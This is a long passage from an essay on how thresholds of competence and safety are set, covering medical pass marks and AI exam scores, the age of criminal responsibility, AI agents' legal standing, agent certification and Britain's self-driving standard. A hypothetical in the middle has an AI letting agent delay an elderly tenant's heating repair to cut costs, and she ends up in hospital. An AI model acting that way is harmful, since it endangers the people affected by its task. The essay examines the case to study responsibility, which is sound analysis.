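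Glass also doubted that a minimal level of competence existed for the judges to find. Toxicologists once spoke of a "minimal lethal dose", just large enough to kill nearly every animal of a species, while a slightly smaller dose would kill none. They gave up the idea in the 1920s because the dose that kills varies from one animal to another. Glass thought the idea of minimal competence had the same fault. Whatever typing speed someone sets as the minimum for a secretary, there will be a slower typist who has kept her job.

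He also claimed that supply and demand for labour almost entirely determine the pass marks for professions such as medicine and dentistry. He offered no figures, and the claim seems too strong, but there is some evidence for a weaker version. Margolis and colleagues cite work from 1989 which found that boards often lowered the pass marks on licensing tests when practitioners were scarce, although this now goes against professional guidelines.

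Other specialists soon replied that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious. *Standard Setting 101* (Kane and Kane, 2018), an article for people who run bar exams, develops this answer. Kane and Kane agree with Glass that nobody discovers a pass mark. They argue that because a board sets the mark, it is useful to ask whether it achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is accurate.

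Kane and Kane compare the pass mark to the standard dose of a painkiller. A very small dose does nothing, then relief increases quickly over some range, and beyond that more of the drug adds little except side effects. Trials can show where that range lies, but someone still has to choose a dose within it by weighing relief against harm. With some drugs, relief rises so steeply that there is little to disagree about, but with others it rises gradually over a wide range of doses, and Kane and Kane admit that licensing exams usually resemble the second kind.

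In their view, a board can defend its pass mark if it followed accepted procedures with relevant data, set a mark that is not obviously wrong, and applies it consistently. The board also has to weigh the consequences of false passes against those of false fails. Even a small rise in the mark can affect some groups much more than others. If the mark is near the middle of one group's scores and at the bottom of another's, raising it will fail many more people in the first group.

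Kane divided the justification of a pass mark into two claims. The first is that the score corresponds to the intended level of competence, which researchers can test. The second is that this level is the right one to require, which depends partly on facts about consequences and partly on values. For example, no experiment will show how many competent candidates a state should be willing to turn away to keep out one dangerous doctor. Glass's objection mostly concerns this second claim.

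Glass's alternative was to drop absolute standards and ask only whether performance is getting better or worse. That may suit a school district, which can adjust its teaching a little each year and check the results. But a medical board has to decide whether a particular graduate may treat patients, and it can't do that by comparing this year's class with last year's. Glass conceded that his approach brings the problem back in another form, since someone must decide how large a decline is tolerable.

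Kane's reply seems right about what a pass mark is, but each board still has to show that its number does more good than harm. A careful procedure shows only that nobody picked the number on a whim. The benefit is hard to prove because people who fail don't go on to practise, so nobody can count the mistakes they would have made. John Norcini and colleagues came close in 2014, when they studied foreign-trained doctors in Pennsylvania and found that each extra point on Step 2 was associated with a slightly lower death rate among their hospital patients. This is good evidence that the exam measures something that matters to patients. But Glass would have expected the same result, because a steady improvement with each point does not single out 214 or 218. When USMLE announced the rise from 214 to 218, it described its procedure but did not estimate how many more candidates would fail or how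 patients would benefit.

### AI models and professional exams

AI developers and researchers began comparing language models with these pass marks in earnest in 2023. Early that year, Tiffany Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had scored at or near the pass mark on publicly available sample questions for all three Steps. Within a few months, Harsha Nori and colleagues reported that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, had scored more than 20 points above the pass mark. OpenAI also said that GPT-4 had scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez, a legal scholar and cognitive scientist, later estimated that GPT-4's score was at about the 48th percentile among people who had passed.

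Scores have risen since then. In August 2025 Shansong Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-5 had answered about 95 per cent of a set of USMLE sample questions correctly. Human candidates have typically needed around 60 per cent to pass. Later models have little room to improve on GPT-5's score, so the exam is no longer much use for comparing them. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data, although it would be hard to explain the whole rise that way.

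A pass of this size would be remarkable in a medical student, but it means less for a model. Margolis and colleagues describe a licence as resting on three requirements, which are education, supervised experience and one or more exams. The exam only has to sample a candidate's knowledge because the other two cover much of what it leaves out. By the time a doctor practises alone she has examined hundreds of patients while someone senior watched, and has probably learned to notice when a patient is too frightened to mention the main symptom. A model that answers the same questions has met one requirement out of three. (Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals uses supervised practice as a route to authority.)

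In the Angoff method, each judge imagines a barely competent *person* and predicts that person's answers. She can do this because she has taught or worked with such people and knows roughly what else they can do. A human who recognises a rare hormone disorder almost certainly knows how to take a pulse. A model's abilities needn't go together in this way, so it might answer the hardest question on the paper and miss something that no medical student would. The pass mark doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on how many answers are right. A model that scores 62 per cent is therefore not the borderline candidate the judges had in mind, and it isn't clear what a borderline model would be.

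Exam questions also leave part of a doctor's work untested, because someone has already collected the symptoms, left out most of the irrelevant ones and listed the possible answers. From 2004 to 2020 the USMLE included Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which candidates questioned and examined actors playing patients. The exam's owners suspended this part during the pandemic and then abolished it. Medical schools and hospitals still judge those skills in human candidates, but a model's high score on the remaining Steps does not show whether it has them.

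### The Oxford study

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when the patient has to supply the information. They recruited 1,298 members of the British public and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

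Working alone from the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in about 56 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 35 per cent of cases and chose correctly in under 45 per cent. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, later revised) notes in its summary of the trial that these users were no better than the control group at deciding what to do and worse at identifying the condition.

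Bean and colleagues traced the failures to both the users and the models. Users left out important symptoms, and they often failed to pick out the right condition when a model mentioned it among other suggestions. The researchers also gave the models exam-style questions on the same conditions and had them talk to simulated patients, but neither test predicted how badly real people would do.

The journal version came out in 2026, but the trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may ask better questions or give clearer recommendations. The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness, and a person with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how large the gap is today, but much better evidence that a model can score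 well on an exam without helping its users. These models had the knowledge, and their users still did no better than people without them.

Medical training does not automatically close the gap. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and the others about 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored far higher than either group. The doctors had all the information in front of them, so the more likely problem is that they didn't know when to trust the model over their own judgement.

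More recent results are better for AI. In 2025 researchers at Google published a test of AMIE, a system they had trained to question patients by text chat. Specialists who read the transcripts rated it above primary-care doctors on most measures, including diagnostic accuracy. The test resembles the abolished clinical skills exam more than a multiple-choice paper, and it suggests that a model can learn to draw out the symptoms that Bean's participants left out. But the patients were trained actors, and most doctors are not used to consulting by text.

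Also in 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 real visits. Clinicians with an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes made about 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the study found no clear difference in how patients said they fared. The assistant was built into the clinics' routine and gave warnings without being asked, which may explain why it helped when GPT-4 had not helped Goh's doctors.

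A board setting a pass mark for a public medical chatbot would have to score people using the chatbot as well as the chatbot itself. Its panel would need to imagine a user and chatbot that are barely adequate together, and decide whether doing as well as someone with a search engine is enough. Nobody yet has as much experience with such pairs as medical teachers have with weak students.

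## The age of criminal responsibility and the legal standing of AI agents

The state can prosecute a child once she reaches the age of criminal responsibility, which is ten in England and Wales. Reaching that age gives her no new authority, whereas passing a licensing exam gives a graduate authority over patients. If two classmates set fire to a shed when one is nine and the other turned ten the day before, prosecutors can charge only the older one, though social workers may step in with both.

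### Ten, twelve or fourteen

Other places set a higher age. Scotland raised its age from 8 to 12 through a 2019 Act that took full effect in 2021. In Germany the age is 14, and a court may convict a defendant under 18 only if he was mature enough to see that the act was wrong and to behave accordingly. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, in *General comment No. 24 on children’s rights in the child justice system* (2019), urges every state to set the age at 14 or higher and praises those that have chosen 15 or 16. In June 2026 the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, also recommended 14 for that jurisdiction in *Reviewing the minimum age of criminal responsibility*.

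England's age of criminal responsibility has been 10 since 1963, when Parliament raised it from 8. The Bar Council recounts that an amendment from Lady Wootton to make it 12 had passed against the government's wishes, and the Lord Chancellor then got it reduced to 10. Both sides argued that children who broke the law needed supervision, but they disagreed about whether the criminal courts would provide it better than some educational arrangement. The choice of age therefore depended at least as much on which institutions people thought should supervise children as on what they thought ten-year-olds understood.

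### The presumption that a child did not know better

Until 1998, English law had an intermediate stage in which a child of 10 to 13 was presumed *doli incapax* ("incapable of wrong") unless prosecutors proved otherwise. The Court of Appeal set out the requirements in *PF v R* (2017), a case about acts a man had allegedly committed as a boy, when the old rule applied. Prosecutors had to prove that the child committed the crime, with whatever intention it required, and that he knew it was seriously wrong and not just naughty. However horrifying the act was, it could not by itself prove that he knew this, so prosecutors needed separate evidence, such as what he said or did at the time.

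This was a demanding test. In *R v JTB* (2009), the House of Lords described a 1981 case in which two boys, aged 13 and 11, broke into a school, stole items and defaced it with twelve tubes of duplicating ink. The magistrates convicted them because ordinary boys of those ages would have known better. A higher court quashed the convictions because nobody had shown that these two boys had the understanding of ordinary boys. In a later case, an eleven-year-old who threw bricks at a police vehicle and ran off also escaped conviction, because running away might only have meant that he thought he had been naughty.

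The legal scholar Glanville Williams questioned the presumption in 1954. He wrote that it had once saved children from the gallows but now mostly saved them from probation officers and foster parents, and that it gave the most protection to the children with the most warped morals. Forty years later, the judge Sir John Laws tried to abolish it in a ruling on a twelve-year-old who had held a motorcycle's handlebars while another youth forced the lock. The House of Lords overruled him in 1995 because it held that only Parliament could make such a large change, although several of its judges urged Parliament to look at the matter.

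According to Hansard (1995), the government held in 1990 that the presumption made proper allowance for children whose understanding was still developing. In 1997 a new government called it "contrary to common sense" and asked for views. Of the 180 people and organisations that responded on this point, 111 wanted to abolish the presumption, 21 wanted to keep it, and 48 wanted to reverse it, so that the child would have to prove that he had not known better. Section 34 of the *Crime and Disorder Act 1998* abolished the presumption.

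The wording left some doubt about whether a child could still raise the point in his defence. In 2009 the House of Lords decided that he could not, and dismissed the appeal of a boy who was twelve when he committed the offences and had told the police that he did not think he was doing wrong. Prosecutors must still prove any intention that the crime requires, but whether the child understood that the act was wrong can now affect only his sentence.

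In Murray's terms, Parliament replaced a functional test with a status test in 1998. Seven years later, in the Mental Capacity Act, it chose a functional test for adults. Each reform responded to the mistakes that seemed worse at the time. In 1998, ministers worried that children who knew their actions were wrong were going free. With an age threshold of 10 and no further test, courts will instead convict some children who did not understand that their actions were wrong.

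*The Logic and Value of the Presumption of Doli Incapax* defends the old test and argues that raising the minimum age would not be enough. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child opposes such tests because, in its experience, they leave too much to the court's discretion and lead to discrimination. Laws had similarly complained that the English rule convicted children from "good homes" more readily than others. Both positions may be sound, since a child's understanding is a better basis for blame than his age, but courts can be bad at assessing it.

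### What the developmental evidence supports

Delmage, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility Internationally*, describe youth as an indicator of brain development. Age is therefore a proxy, and a fair one. The UN committee notes that abstract reasoning is still developing at 12 and 13, and concludes that children of that age are unlikely to understand the impact of their actions or to follow criminal proceedings.

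"Unlikely" seems too strong for the second claim. In 2003 Thomas Grisso, who had earlier helped to devise the four-ability test for patients, published a study with colleagues that tested about 1,400 people aged 11 to 24 on abilities a defendant needs at trial, such as understanding what a lawyer is for. About a third of those aged 11 to 13, and about a fifth of those aged 14 and 15, did as badly as mentally ill adults whom a court would probably find unfit for trial. A minimum age of 14 would protect everyone in the younger group, including the two-thirds who did better, but not the fifth of 14- and 15-year-olds who did as badly as those adults.

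The right age also depends on which ability matters. Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries and reported in 2019 that reasoning in calm conditions reached adult levels at around 16, while self-restraint kept improving after 18. A legislator might defend a low age if all that matters is whether a child can tell right from wrong, or an age of 20 if impulse control matters too. *Psychometric Challenges in the Measurement of Constructs Underlying Criminal Responsibility* adds that some of the relevant traits do not develop in a straight line, so age is an even less exact guide to them.

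The murder of the toddler James Bulger in 1993 shows that a child can have some of these abilities and lack others. His killers were ten. The presumption still applied, but prosecutors satisfied the jury that both boys had known that what they did was seriously wrong. The European Court of Human Rights later held that their trial had been unfair because they could not participate in it effectively, as The Justice Gap recalls in *Ministers to look at age of criminal responsibility*.

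The UN committee treated 12 as the lowest acceptable age in 2007 and raised it to 14 in 2019, citing newer science. The same science shows that brains keep maturing into the early twenties, but the committee did not recommend 21. Legislators elsewhere have moved the other way. *Oikeusministeri* (2026), an article in Demokraatti, reported in April 2026 that Sweden planned to lower its age from 15 to 13 that July, and that Finland's justice minister wanted to examine a similar change. The Swedish plan did not reflect any increase in the maturity of thirteen-year-olds, and in Finland the background included gangs that recruit children to commit crimes.

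Some of the best evidence for a higher age of criminal responsibility concerns reoffending and public safety rather than children's capacity. The Bar Council argues that early contact with the criminal courts makes children more likely to offend again. Nation.Cymru's *Raise age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, says Bar Council* quotes the Bar Council's figures for the year to March 2025, when courts found 1,590 children aged between 10 and 14 guilty and sent 22 of them straight to custody. If so few are dangerous enough to lock up, public safety is a weak reason for prosecuting the rest, even if they all understood what they were doing. The government has promised to consider the Bar Council's findings but has not promised to change the age.

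### Could an AI system be responsible?

An AI system's age can't show how much it understands, so anyone who wanted to hold one responsible would need a functional test of its understanding. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions, to manage his flats, and tells it to keep costs down. In January it puts off repairing an elderly tenant's boiler for three weeks, and she goes to hospital with hypothermia.

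In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice in which it can do right or wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge whether its options are right or wrong, and have the control needed to choose between them. List and Pettit argued that an organised group, such as a company, church or government, can meet these conditions as a body.

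The boiler decision was plainly a moral one, and the agent had some control, since it could have called a plumber. The second condition, understanding, is harder to assess. If asked, a good language model would probably explain that it is wrong to leave an old woman without heating in January. But, as in the capacity interview, a fluent answer is weak evidence of understanding. Under the old English rule, courts at least looked at the right kind of evidence, conduct beyond the act itself. An investigator might check whether the agent departs from its cost target when a tenant's health is at risk but keeps to it when only the paintwork is at risk. List and Pettit do not specify how much understanding is enough, so someone would also have to set a threshold here.

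In 2021 List extended the argument to AI. He saw no reason why an artificial system could not meet the conditions if engineers designed it to make moral judgements and act on them. He suggested that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability. Great Britain's law on self-driving vehicles similarly moves some of the driver's liability to a company.

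The main objection is that a company's moral understanding comes from its people. Its directors know what it is like to be cold, and they can feel ashamed or lose money. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in the same year that an agent without feelings cannot be a moral agent because it doesn't really understand what it means to hurt someone. List could reply that his conditions concern what an agent can judge and do, regardless of what it feels. That position is consistent, but it doesn't explain what blaming such a system would achieve, since blame usually works on people who mind being blamed.

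Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders offered a way round this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. They define good and evil by a threshold that someone sets on the agent's observable behaviour. The agent is good if it always stays within the threshold and evil if it sometimes does not.

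On this account, the letting agent is a moral agent and the source of the tenant's illness, but nobody needs to blame it. Engineers would correct, disconnect or delete it. This is practical because they can act without first deciding whether it has a mind. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson objected in 2006 that a computer system acts as it does because of what its designers and users intended, and that calling it a moral agent draws attention away from them. She seems right in the boiler case, since the landlord chose the cost target and someone at the software company decided that the agent could postpone heating repairs without asking.

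Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a person can be responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it to some degree. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may follow rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot see. Neither of them then has enough control to be held responsible, and the machine cannot properly be blamed either, so there is a "responsibility gap". Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

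Critics reply that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not predict the exact outcome. A man who leaves a strange dog alone with a toddler cannot excuse himself by saying he had no idea it would bite her hand. On this view, the landlord is responsible even if he did not foresee the three weeks in January, because he put an unpredictable program in charge of a building full of tenants, with a cost target and no rule about heating. This answer closes much of the gap, but not in cases where everyone took reasonable care and nobody expected that kind of harm. The law can still make someone pay in those cases through strict liability, which requires no fault. John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, has pointed out that some victims want a culprit as well as compensation.

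### Legal personality without a mind

A company becomes a legal person when somebody registers it. It can then own a building, sign a lease and appear in court as a defendant, and no official checks whether it understands any of this. Legislators allow this because it lets investors pool their money without risking their personal assets and gives creditors one body to sue. In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with the Māori people who live along it, and provided for two human guardians to act on its behalf. An AI system therefore wouldn't need a mind to be given legal personality, but someone would have to say what purpose that would serve.

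In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a long-term legal status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The other options it listed included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

In April 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal status as electronic persons. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing model of legal status suited robots, because one based on human beings would bring human rights with it and one based on companies would assume that people were directing the robot. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that manufacturers could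 use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability.

In the boiler case, for example, if the letting agent were a legal person with no money, the tenant could win her lawsuit and collect nothing. Lawmakers could require the agent to hold assets or insurance, but it would be much easier to require the landlord or the software company to insure themselves. The European Parliament came round to this view in 2020, when it said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU has since extended its rules on defective products to software, under a directive that member states must apply from December 2026.

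Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes plants, bodies of water and the weather. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for nature as about personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further, declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property or managing a company.

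These laws test only status, since nothing an AI system could do would meet them. They keep liability with people and companies, which is sensible for now, but they may be easier to get around than they look. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. The company would then be a legal person run by the program. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept the arrangement.

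Legal status can also be partial. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. A court could then find that an AI letting agent had broken housing law. That finding would help to establish what its owner or developer had done wrong, but a person or company would still have to pay for the breach.

### How little an agent needs

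In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal, and can change the principal's legal position. The law requires little ability of an agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that judges often follow, almost any person can be one. In the United States, a fifteen-year-old can buy a car as her father's agent and bind him to the contract, although she could usually cancel a contract she made for herself. The agent's own capacity mainly affects her own obligations.

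This makes sense because the father bears most of the risk. He decides whether his daughter is capable of doing the job, and if she pays too much, he has himself to blame. The car dealer only needs to know that the father can be relied on to pay.

Many AI agents would therefore easily qualify as legal agents on ability alone, but the *Restatement* excludes them because a legal agent must be a person, able to hold rights and owe duties. This is because an agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal can sue if the agent breaches those duties. A program has no duties and nobody can sue it. The *Restatement*'s comments describe computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and add that a malfunction has the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other tool, even if neither designer nor user expected it.

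An AI agent treated as a tool can still make a contract for its user. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it at the time. A company can also be liable for what its software tells customers. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

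The rule suits a chatbot that gives out wrong information. It fits less well when a program negotiates for days with other programs and reaches a result its user never intended. Courts have had centuries to work out when a human agent who exceeds her authority still binds her principal, but little chance to do the same for software. The low threshold for human agents also depends on the principal being able to judge whom he appoints, as a father can judge his daughter. Most people who let an AI agent do their shopping know very little about it.

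### Certifying agents task by task

One response is to have someone else judge. This is most needed when an agent works inside a person's account on a website, because the company that runs the site also has a stake. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over software that shopped from inside customers' Amazon accounts.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should control this kind of access. If the platform does, it can protect its systems but can also shut out useful competitors, and developers who fear being shut out will invest less. If users do, developers may neglect risks to other people. Zhang and Xu propose a middle course in which an agent certified as meeting a published standard would gain protected access, so the platform could no longer refuse it merely for being automated. The platform could still refuse an uncertified agent, or suspend a certified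 one on evidence that it had broken the rules.

The certificate would cover only particular tasks. An agent cleared to compare products could not buy one, and an agent cleared to summarise messages could not send them. Requirements would be stricter for actions that were harder to undo, involved more money or could hurt third parties. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sorts tasks in a similar way. It proposes giving an agent more freedom to draft an email than to send one, and closer oversight of work whose results are hard to check.

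For an agent to pass, Zhang and Xu would require competence at the task, explicit permission that the user can withdraw at any time, and reliable logs of what the agent did. The agent would also have to stay within limits on how much data it collects and how heavily it loads the site, and its provider would have to accept responsibility if it went beyond its instructions. Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2025 that agents carry digital credentials showing whom they act for. A shop could use these to check that an agent is authorised, but not that it does the task well.

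The evidence that certification would work is still theoretical. Zhang and Xu simulated it with numbers they chose for illustration. In a setting loosely based on online shopping, developers invested 47 per cent of the ideal amount when the platform had control and 94 per cent under certification. The simulated benefit from this extra investment was 3.73 billion dollars a year, compared with only 0.05 billion from the direct reduction in risk. The simulation therefore supports giving developers secure access more than it supports expecting safer agents.

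Their model leaves open who should issue the certificates. The platform knows its own systems best, but it may sell a rival assistant and could fail competitors on the pretext of safety. A government agency would have more authority and less reason to favour anyone, but its standards might be out of date by the time it published them. Zhang and Xu see most promise in independent auditors under public oversight when the stakes are high or the platform competes with the agents. They would leave low-risk cases to the platform. Auditors would have a conflict of interest if the developers they assess also paid them, so Zhang and Xu want rules on such conflicts and a right of appeal. The auditors would only assess the agents, and someone else would have to decide how much risk a certified agent may pose to people who never agreed to use it.

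## Great Britain's safety standard for self-driving vehicles

In Great Britain, the Secretary of State for Transport will decide how much risk a driverless taxi may pose to pedestrians, who never agreed to use it. Parliament gave ministers that job in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and tied the limit to how well careful and competent people drive.

### The self-driving test

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". It travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road, ready to step in. A car that steers itself while the driver watches the traffic does not pass, even if it steers well.

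A pass applies only to particular circumstances, as a finding of mental capacity does. The Secretary of State could authorise a car for motorways in dry weather but not for city streets or snow.

The law defines "safely" as to an "acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, but Parliament did not define what is acceptable. It told the Secretary of State to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making British roads safer with them than without them. A fleet could achieve one aim and miss the other. If cheap driverless taxis drew people off trains, which are much safer per mile than cars, road deaths might rise even though every taxi drove well.

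Ministers must consult manufacturers, road users and road-safety groups, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement. Until then, ministers cannot authorise any vehicle. Later versions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the statement when assessing a vehicle but is not bound by it.

### Choosing "careful and competent"

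The phrase comes from the law on human drivers. Driving worse than a competent and careful driver would is careless driving, and driving far worse is dangerous driving. Courts make no allowance for inexperience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a civil case, the Court of Appeal held a learner on her third lesson to the same standard as a qualified driver.

From 2018 to 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission reviewed how the law should treat self-driving vehicles. They suggested three possible standards: that a vehicle be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver.

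The average driver's crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it is a lower standard than it sounds. Suppose careful drivers crash twice per million miles, while impaired or distracted drivers cover a tenth of all miles and crash 12 times per million. The average is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 crashes per million miles. A car that crashed 2.5 times per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. Never causing an accident is a much stricter standard, since even careful drivers occasionally make mistakes.

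Everyone who replied to the Commissions on this point agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions left the choice to ministers. In 2022 the government proposed "competent and careful". *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport consultation paper that contains the draft statement, reports that 56 per cent of respondents supported this standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

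The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. In June 2026 the department chose an equivalent standard. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that many of the behaviours suggested for one were already listed under careful and competent driving. It also wanted to match a forthcoming United Nations regulation, so that manufacturers would not face extra requirements in Britain.

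The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The transport-technology association ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), and the technology trade body techUK also supported it. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that the department would analyse the replies before Parliament votes on a final version. The government hopes the whole framework will be in force in 2027.

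The UN regulation is further along. On 24 June 2026, countries at a UN forum on vehicle standards voted for it, and news outlets reported it as adopted. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the vote was unanimous among the countries taking part under the 1958 treaty to which Britain belongs. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

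### Turning the phrase into a test

A jury applies the phrase "careful and competent" to one piece of driving after it has happened, but an authority deciding whether to allow a car on the road has to apply it in advance to every situation the car may meet. When the department asked in 2025 what careful and competent driving consists of, it got no clear definition. Most respondents listed behaviours, such as braking smoothly or spotting hazards early. The department sorted these into five themes, which account for most of its ten draft principles.

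| Theme | What the draft principles require of the vehicle |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicle control | Keep control at all times |
| Hazards | Predict, detect and respond to hazards |
| Traffic rules | Follow traffic law and the Highway Code |
| Other road users | Behave predictably; interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk; interact safely with emergency services |
| Road conditions | Adapt to road and weather conditions |
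| Added for automated vehicles | Stay within its design limits; suit the territory where it operates |
| Overall result | Improve road safety for everyone |

None of the principles has a pass mark. In bad weather, for example, a car should adjust its driving and keep "safe margins", but the draft does not say how wide the margins should be.

The department also commissioned research on what the public thinks of the phrase "careful and competent". Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues held six workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver. They often found the phrase ambiguous. Like the people who answered the department's questions, they described good driving as behaviour, such as choosing a suitable speed, and seldom mentioned crash rates. One suggested using the advanced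 driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. The workshops can show how people reason about the standard, but six are too few to estimate how many people in the country would accept it.

Officials have begun to work out how to test self-driving cars. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the British driving test, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle types, have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess people. They plan to use it first on applications to run commercial pilots, and the department expects it to help with full authorisation later. A learner can pass the ordinary driving test with up to 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones, but the consultation paper gives no equivalent limit for a self-driving car.

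The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete benchmark for systems that keep a car in its lane. It defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to qualify for the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. An assessor could therefore compare the car's driving with that of real people who meet the definition, on the same road. This resembles the borderline-group method for setting a medical pass mark, which also uses real candidates instead of imaginary ones. The benchmark still depends on someone's decision about how well a trainee examiner must drive.

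Engineers can also model a hypothetical driver. Guidance in an earlier UN regulation, on lane-keeping systems, describes how a competent and careful driver would respond to a car cutting in front. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car would travel about 19 metres before braking began. The automated system should avoid any crash that this driver could have avoided. This test is clear, but it applies only to this kind of emergency.

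The department also infers that if vehicles *behave* like careful and competent drivers, they will be as safe as those drivers. This inference is plausible but nobody has shown it to be true, and it is weakest where a machine fails in a way that people don't. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi owned by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, as a driver normally should after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. A driving examiner would be unlikely to check whether a learner knows not to move off with someone under the car.

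The UN regulation deals with this problem by relying less on driving tests. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations by the UN agency behind the regulation, describes rules that depend mainly on how the manufacturer manages safety, how it monitors its vehicles in use, and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. A good safety case might cover strange failures that no test drive would reveal.

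Manufacturers also have a large part in interpreting the standard. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance that the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026. Each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, using either a model driver or a list of behaviours. The authority would have to judge this explanation as well as the car. Some people who answered the department's 2025 questions objected to relying on manufacturers in this way. The department's summary of their replies, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports complaints that companies' safety cases would get too little independent scrutiny compared with human drivers or new medicines.

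### Why there is no numerical target

Some respondents and workshop participants wanted a numerical threshold, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined to set one, mainly because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle has met it. It also noted that risk varies between types of road and that some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. In addition, ministers have to decide before a fleet has driven and its collisions can be counted.

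Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If deaths are independent of one another and a fleet causes *r* deaths per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). For 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are must have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a death:

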